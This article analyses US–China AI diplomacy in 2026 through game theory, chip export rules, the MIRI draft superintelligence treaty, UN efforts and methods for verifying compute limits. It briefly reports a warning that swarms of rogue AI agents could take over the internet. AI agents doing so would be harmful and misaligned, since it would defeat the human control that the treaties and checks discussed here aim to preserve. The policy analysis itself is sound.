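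Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to slow AI development together. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the call came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve that lead, so China has reason to distrust even a sincere proposal.

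Tsinghua CISS finds contradictions in both governments' policies. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat. In China, a national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Tsinghua CISS warns that such reciprocal actions could undermine the dialogue.

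Chinese officials see AI risk as more than an American pretext, however. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

The American and Chinese critics also give each other reasons for suspicion. McGuire recommends limited talks alongside maximum pressure, which is close to what Chen accuses Washington of planning.

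### Safety advocates

Connor Leahy runs the American branch of ControlAI, a non-profit that works on AI's threat to human survival. His group advised Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Leahy told the same newspaper that the most likely "point of no return" is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to train better ones. If he is right, an agreement has to stop some AI development before that point, which a promise to keep talking doesn't do.

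Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He may be wrong, and he sells the technology he is warning about. But the two governments took four months to arrange one day of talks, so their dialogue would be too slow if he is right about the timing.

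Vague statements could also do harm by taking the place of laws. In September, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks. That month, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An understanding with Xi would give him another argument against a law, though there is no public evidence that a summit has reduced support for any AI bill. People who fear advanced AI also disagree about leaders' talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted more from them, and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

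### When a promise is believable

Game theorists study promises like these with small numerical examples. Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back on AI or race. The points below show how good each outcome is for each country.

| What the countries do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

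In the assurance game, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing, with a payoff of 2 instead of 0. So a promise to hold back can be worth keeping if the other side believes it and makes the same promise.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns a country 4p on average, while racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be more than two-thirds. A country that thought its rival was 60 per cent likely to hold back should still race.

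In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back with probability p, a country's expected payoff is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from racing and 4p from holding back. Racing has the higher payoff for every value of p, even when the country is certain that its rival will hold back. In a single round, a country therefore always does better by breaking a promise to hold back, and its rival has no reason to believe the promise.

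The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can fail even in games like the first one. Suppose a country has already decided to race. In the assurance game it gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it wants the rival to hold back and will promise restraint. A sincere country would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. Economists call such promises cheap talk, meaning statements that do not bind the speaker or directly affect its payoff.

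Talks can still help despite Aumann's objection. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, so a country races only if it doubts that its rival will hold back. If each government understands that the other sees the game this way, an exchange of promises might raise their confidence above two-thirds. But Aumann argues that the promises alone don't justify that confidence.

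Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can give them reason to keep a promise even in the prisoner's dilemma. A country that breaks its promise gains one point in that round, 5 instead of 4, but loses two points in each later round in which its rival races. Both countries may therefore keep the promise if they expect enough further rounds and can see when the other cheats. The first condition is doubtful for AI. Some researchers think the first company to master recursive self-improvement could pull so far ahead that its competitors could never catch up. A country that believed this would not expect its rival to be able to punish it later.

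### What the governments say about winning

The points are invented, and nobody can measure the real values. But the two governments' remarks about the race give some idea of how much they think a country would gain by racing alone.

Trump said in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". After the September summit he told reporters, according to CBS News, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead over China at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Even Steve Daines, a Republican senator who praised the summit, said it was very important to keep leading in AI, as IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports. These are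 the views of people who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma and expect their country to win.

Chinese officials use more cooperative language. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, notes that Wang Yi, in his account of the May summit, called for preventing "a zero-sum game". Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the real winners would be the firms that put AI to work in factories, not those that built the models. If China's leaders agree with him, they should see less to gain from building the most powerful model alone, which would put them closer to the assurance game.

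Chinese state media are more combative. A Global Times commentary in July described the AI race as moving to "more specific and hard-fought fronts". Aumann's objection applies to the gentler Chinese statements too, because a country that is behind, whatever its own plans, would want the country ahead to slow down.

The two governments may be competing on some subjects and not on others. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. He has a point, but that promise is easy to believe mainly because it would change so little. A promise to delay a more capable model would matter much more, but the talk of winning makes it hard to believe.

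This could change if leaders came to fear that a country racing alone might lose control of its own systems. Racing alone would then be worth less to them, perhaps 3 points instead of 5. Trump's remark in November that AI "may be too super" is a small sign of such a change, but his government was tightening its chip rules in the same week.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

The rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November closed a gap in the older controls. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

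An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting work between buildings. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

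The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer that depends heavily on overseas data centres. According to this person, Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those centres entirely. If the forecast is right, one American rule with a numerical limit will slow a frontier developer more than any joint statement by the two presidents has.

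The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed it through. He also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The rule may not have been planned as a message to Xi. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving a customer suspected of helping to divert chips to China, and the Commerce Department was being criticized for not stopping such diversion. Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, told Global Times that domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments were driving the policy.

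China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its statement did not specify what Washington had promised. In June, three weeks after the Beijing summit, the ministry had also objected to an American move against chip "loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). An undefined consensus can create a new grievance because either government can accuse the other of breaking it.

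Chip controls could strengthen a Chinese promise of restraint but weaken an American one. McGuire's strategy depends on reducing what China can gain by racing, which would give China less reason to break such a promise. But the same controls protect what the United States can gain by racing, and give Beijing reason to think the Americans intend to race. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks and concentrate on shared technical risks such as cyberattacks and misuse in weapons. That could make meetings easier, but Chinese officials would still draw conclusions from the controls.

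### The dispute over copied models

The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. In July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of copying American models and using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, its latest major model (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot attributes the model's gains to its own design changes.

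Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry with Beijing's encouragement. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials complained that some of this copying could amount to theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month, Bessent publicly threatened sanctions over copying while his government was preparing the AI talks.

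Copying can also reduce what a country gains by racing. If Chinese firms can reproduce much of an American advance within months, the United States gains less by racing alone, and if the United States slows down, Chinese firms have less to copy. That might make mutual restraint more attractive to both countries. American companies are instead trying to block the copying, which is reasonable for a business but makes being ahead more valuable again.

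### When a leader leaves or changes his mind

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. He meant it as a compliment, but an arrangement that depends on both men staying in office is weak. Trump has about two years left, while Xi faces no term limit. Beijing therefore has to assume that any personal understanding about AI could expire in January 2029. When a promise has a known end date, each side has less future cooperation to lose by breaking it.

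The Geneva talks lapsed after a change of president, although they had already stalled. An understanding could also lapse while Trump and Xi are both still in power. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing them within ten weeks, and he could reverse himself as quickly. On the day he announced them, he said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it no chips at all, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente between the two countries.

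The 1972 treaty with Moscow limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate range each lasted about three decades, long after the leaders who signed them had left office, while the Geneva dialogue met only once. Defenders of leaders' talks can reply that governments abandon treaties too. George W. Bush took the United States out of the first treaty and Trump left the second. Neither president needed a Senate vote to leave, but both treaties required six months' notice.

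An informal promise can last as long as a treaty if it is easy to keep. The statement on nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen dates from Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and it has never required any of these governments to give up a weapon. Bush left the missile defence treaty because he wanted to build defences that it restricted. Trump's successor could easily keep an AI alert channel, which restricts nothing. A limit on training more powerful models would be much harder to preserve, because a new president who wanted to win the AI race would have a reason to drop it.

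## The case for a treaty

Supporters of an AI treaty think burdensome limits must outlast the leaders who agree to them. A treaty continues to bind later governments unless they formally withdraw.

A treaty can also lead to laws that bind companies, which a president's promise doesn't do by itself. After the United States ratified the ban on chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Congress passed laws applying them to American firms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite both as precedents for AI and argue that an agreement must cover every country that could build the most capable systems. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together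 but let others continue, the next developer might need a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a deal between two presidents would only delay the development of such systems.

Finally, a treaty can set penalties. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She thought it should, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Barbados could pass such a law, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no assets on the island. A treaty could require the company's home government to help collect.

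### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their draft gives the institute's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. An earlier attempt by others, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles with specific limits and deadlines, although Scher and his colleagues describe many of the numbers as guesses.

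The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would decide by consensus and could later admit others. Any state could join the agreement, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states that didn't. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

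The draft's main limits are compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule on training applies, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the limit. Governments can't recall models that anyone can already download, so the draft sets a lower limit on training those models further.

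| Training run | What the draft requires | Time on sixteen H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Nothing | Up to 7.3 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | A report in advance, approved methods, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than 73 days |

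The last column uses sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips because that is the largest cluster the draft would leave unregistered. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses the 8-bit setting and gets half the chip's maximum speed, or 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take roughly 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² operations. Reaching the main limit of 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years, so breaking it with an unregistered cluster would be possible but hardly worth the trouble.

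The registration limit does less to protect the rule on older models. On the same assumptions, sixteen chips would reach 10²³ operations in 73 days, so a small group could download a strong model and train it past the legal limit in that time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to be in the building before a violation began.

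Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For small clusters, the register would therefore depend heavily on sales records, informants and owners' honesty.

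Governments already write rules of this kind. The American export rule of November 2026 sets a limit about 47 times the draft treaty's threshold of sixteen H100 chips (about 253,000 in the rule's units). The larger difference is political, because the treaty would restrict American companies too.

### Why the draft also bans research

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in a week, and no one would have to report it.

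To prevent this, the draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. Its authors put the number of researchers at the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to monitor. But they concede that an alternative approach to AI might need only a handful of people with ordinary computers, whom a register of chips would not find.

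A government would have to decide which ideas its scientists may pursue, possibly for decades. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept for anyone who doesn't share MIRI's fears. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom because it could give unrivalled power to the few people who controlled it.

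### Inspections and force

A member that suspected another of running a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious flaw in an agreement between two countries that distrust each other.

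The draft partly makes up for this with other sources of information. The two governments would keep using their own satellites and intelligence agencies, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations. These methods could give Washington good reason to suspect a hidden Chinese data centre, or Beijing a hidden American one, but Washington might still be unable to get an inspector inside.

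Members would normally respond to a violation with trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a single member with "credible evidence" could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It wouldn't need permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

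Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out this threat makes it a better deterrent. As precedents, they list the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but bombing a Chinese or American data centre would risk nuclear war. The threat is therefore least believable against the two countries the agreement most needs to restrain.

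Under the draft treaty, a country could leave with twelve months' notice, twice what the two American–Soviet missile treaties required. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under control approved by the Council. A government leaving to race ahead on AI would have strong reason to refuse. The commentary on the draft acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

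### The treaty that already exists

States can already sign a binding treaty on AI, but it does not limit how capable a model may become. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must protect privacy and equality when public authorities use AI, and assess the risks to human rights and democracy. They must also make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and give them enough information to challenge decisions based on AI. These rules could help someone refused a welfare payment by an algorithm.

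The convention's exemptions cover much of what Trump and Xi discuss. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It doesn't apply to national defence, or to research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A rule on human involvement in military decisions would therefore fall outside the convention, as would much of the training of new models.

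Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures to meet its aims. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen direct application, the EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The same company could therefore have different duties in different member countries.

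By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, counting the EU. They included Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States, which signed under Biden, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and there was no date for its entry into force. A conference of the parties will review how countries carry it out and will make recommendations, whereas the MIRI draft provides for sanctions and air strikes.

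The two texts show that treaty writers must choose between covering more and making it easy for governments to join. The Council of Europe made joining easy by leaving out the military and much of the research. The MIRI researchers' text covers both, but no government has adopted it.

### Red lines and the United Nations

Supporters of "red lines" want to ban a few uses or behaviours of AI that every country would find unacceptable. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and over 50 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not announced such an agreement.

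A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be an obvious candidate for a treaty. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for such agreements in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments would give up much less than if they halted all frontier training, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a new disease. Enforcing the ban would be harder than agreeing to it, because inspectors would have to find one dangerous conversation among billions, which is harder than counting chips.

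Other appeals have attracted more governments. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). That month, leaders also issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which describes the risks as too large for any state or company to manage alone. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A market as large as the EU could impose that condition and penalise companies without waiting for a treaty.

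The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, and neither can make binding rules. The General Assembly created one of them, a scientific panel of 40 members, in 2025. The panel's preliminary report warned that AI could be used as a destructive tool and is difficult to control, according to *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Such a panel could give treaty negotiators a shared account of the dangers, which the American and Chinese delegations lacked in Geneva in 2024.

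The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and researchers. It first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before. The Dialogue's members are a long way from drafting limits on AI.

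At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants governments to develop it within a year and set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wants independent testing of powerful models and more openness about serious incidents. But his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the framework is not a treaty or a regulation, and would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

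### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

The Trump administration opposes a treaty of this kind. In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. The United States opposed a global regulatory body.

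Supporters of a treaty can partly answer the objection that Trump dislikes "globalist" regulation. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could veto any decision by the Council or its technical staff, so a majority of smaller countries could not outvote it. A two-country council is also closer than a UN agency would be to the "joint guardrails" Trump announced with Xi. But China would have the same veto, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for an American company's training run. Two-thirds of the US Senate seems unlikely to consent to that.

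China sounds more favourable. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The United Nations suits Beijing, which has a permanent veto in the Security Council and good relations with many developing countries. But supporting regulatory frameworks doesn't oblige China to slow its own laboratories, and the joint slowdown that American AI executives proposed in September met with suspicion there.

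The MIRI researchers believe their agreement would give up the American lead, but the Chinese suspicion that a halt would preserve it has some basis. American companies would have to stop training better models, but they could keep running their current ones, which most observers consider the best. Chinese companies could not legally train models to match them. Beijing would probably demand something in return for accepting this. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which might help, though it would reverse the American policy of restricting China's access to computing power.

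Smaller countries would have their own complaint, because the draft would let the Council amend the whole agreement by its own consensus and bind every other member. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and this draft would put that exclusion into law. The draft's justification for the imbalance is that a small council can decide quickly and that any agreement would be unlikely to work without the two leading powers.

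### Public and expert support

The MIRI researchers concede that no political will exists for their agreement today, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. As evidence that concern is widespread, they point to a statement that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed in late 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The signatures show that the idea has many committed supporters, but they can't show what share of the public wants a ban, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

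Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, in a future where AI could outperform humans at every task. The survey is better evidence than a petition, but it measured views on danger rather than support for a treaty. A researcher can fear extinction and still oppose a treaty, perhaps because he expects China to cheat or doesn't want officials deciding what he may study. A useful poll on this proposal would have to mention its drawbacks, including foreign inspectors and a halt that could last decades.

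### Treaties and the speed of AI

Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI changes a great deal in that time. The last column of this table uses an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Agreement | Work began | Signed or opened for signature | Fall in computation over the same number of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, freezing American and Soviet missile launchers | 1969 | 1972 | 27-fold |
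| START I, cutting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | About 1982 | 1991 | About 20,000-fold |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2019 | 2024 | About 240-fold |

START I entered into force three years after it was signed and twelve years after talks began. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. Nobody knows whether the compute needed to train a given model would keep falling for as long as twelve years, so the larger figures are only illustrations. But even three years would matter, because after a 27-fold fall, a model that would now take sixteen H100s two years to train would take them 27 days.

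Supporters of a treaty reply that the American and Soviet governments negotiated START I only intermittently over those nine years, and that SALT I shows rivals can move faster when both want a result. They add that a published draft saves some work once leaders decide to act. The MIRI draft would also let the head of its technical body lower a threshold at once in an emergency, though the Council would have to approve the change within 30 days. Training methods could still improve during negotiations, however, because the ban on research would begin only when the agreement did.

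The draft's treatment of existing models is also becoming outdated. It allows companies to keep running them because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much themselves. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their best models to help train the next ones. Because a treaty would have to cover more the longer governments wait, an agreement negotiated now might have to control how companies use the models they already have, which the MIRI researchers say would require more invasive measures than limits on training.

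Treaty supporters therefore don't want to wait for a complete text. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third stage. The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September would fit the second stage, but they have not promised to avoid such cyberattacks or disclose anything about their countries' models.

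Work on checking compliance would begin in the first stage, before any limits were in place. The researchers cite an estimate that reliable monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their plan would rely on inspectors inside the data centres.

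## The case for building technical checks first

Governments could start developing inspections and monitoring devices before they agree on a treaty. Supporters of this approach argue that leaders can't usefully promise to respect a limit if nobody can measure whether they do. A promise about dangerous abilities needs an agreed test for them, while one to limit training needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

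In the assurance game, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Evidence from the rival's data centres could give it that confidence where a president's promise may not.

Few supporters insist that checks must come before any promise. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. In July 2026, AI company employees had asked in a letter for tools to "deliberately pace" development. Those tools would have to include verification, because a company that slowed down would want to know whether its competitors had done the same.

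### Four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for checking compliance with international rules on AI. The working paper, published by the American research institute RAND, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews but has not been peer reviewed. The plan covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Developers and data-centre owners would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to rule out four kinds of cheating.

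Suppose a company has agreed not to train a model on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. It could break the agreement and lie about its training data, or declare the data truthfully and hope nobody noticed the sequences. It could also train the model secretly, on a cluster it had declared for other work or in a data centre it hadn't declared.

A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the other three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught. Using several checks against the same kind of cheating helps. Two independent methods that each find 70 per cent of hidden data centres would together find 91 per cent, since both would miss only 9 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because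 a state that can hide a building from satellites is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating. Chip tracking and inspections would support them.

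### What each method can find

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips diverted to undeclared sites | What the chips compute; many chips already sold | Where a country's computing power is | Possible with existing inspection methods; older chips are a problem |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips and signs of tampering | Most software; activity between visits | Hardware and security systems | Usable now |
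| Records kept by chips | The code, data and models a chip used | Anything a compromised chip leaves out | Chip designs; also models and data if the security fails | Early versions exist, but hackers could probably defeat them |
| Network monitoring | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypted data; traffic the taps can't reach | Models and data in transit | Mostly at the design stage |
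| Power and other sensors | Large amounts of unexplained computing | Violations within the margin of error | Models and data needed for the comparison | Simple sensors exist; the analysis is unfinished |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the four kinds of cheating | Projects run by a small, loyal team | Anything the staff know | Could start soonest |
| National intelligence | Any of the four, without the other side's consent | Well-guarded projects | Potentially anything | Already in use |

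Inspectors would track chips by checking the location and owner of a random sample from manufacture to destruction. This would make it hard to build a secret cluster from new chips. However, Nvidia alone shipped an estimated four million data-centre processors in 2023, and inspectors would have to trace many of those retroactively. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the technical options, does not cover consumer graphics cards or whether someone could use them to break an agreement.

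Governments could practise technical checks on export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests. It classes on-site inspections as established but invasive, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips gives such audits an immediate use. But Beijing would have little reason to trust a system Washington had built to keep chips away from China.

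Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, but they can't see what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and cites nuclear inspections as a precedent, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras that reveal tampering could cover the time between visits. The host's officials could accompany the inspectors throughout to protect secrets, as they do in nuclear arms control.

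Chips could give the most precise evidence by keeping records of their own work. A security feature called secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could sign a certificate showing which code and data had produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector test a model without seeing its contents or revealing the test questions to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

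The certificates are only as trustworthy as the chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust records from chips designed in the other country.

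Separate monitoring devices reduce the need to trust the AI chips. Network taps would log a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare the sample with the declared work. Capturing all of the data would require manufacturers to redesign the proprietary equipment that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. This would avoid changes to the equipment inside, but it would miss most of the traffic in a training run, which never leaves the building. The proposal is still a schematic design.

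Inspectors could also check whether the work a cluster's owner has declared accounts for all the electricity the cluster used. They would first rerun random parts of a training run on secure computers to see whether they got roughly the same results.

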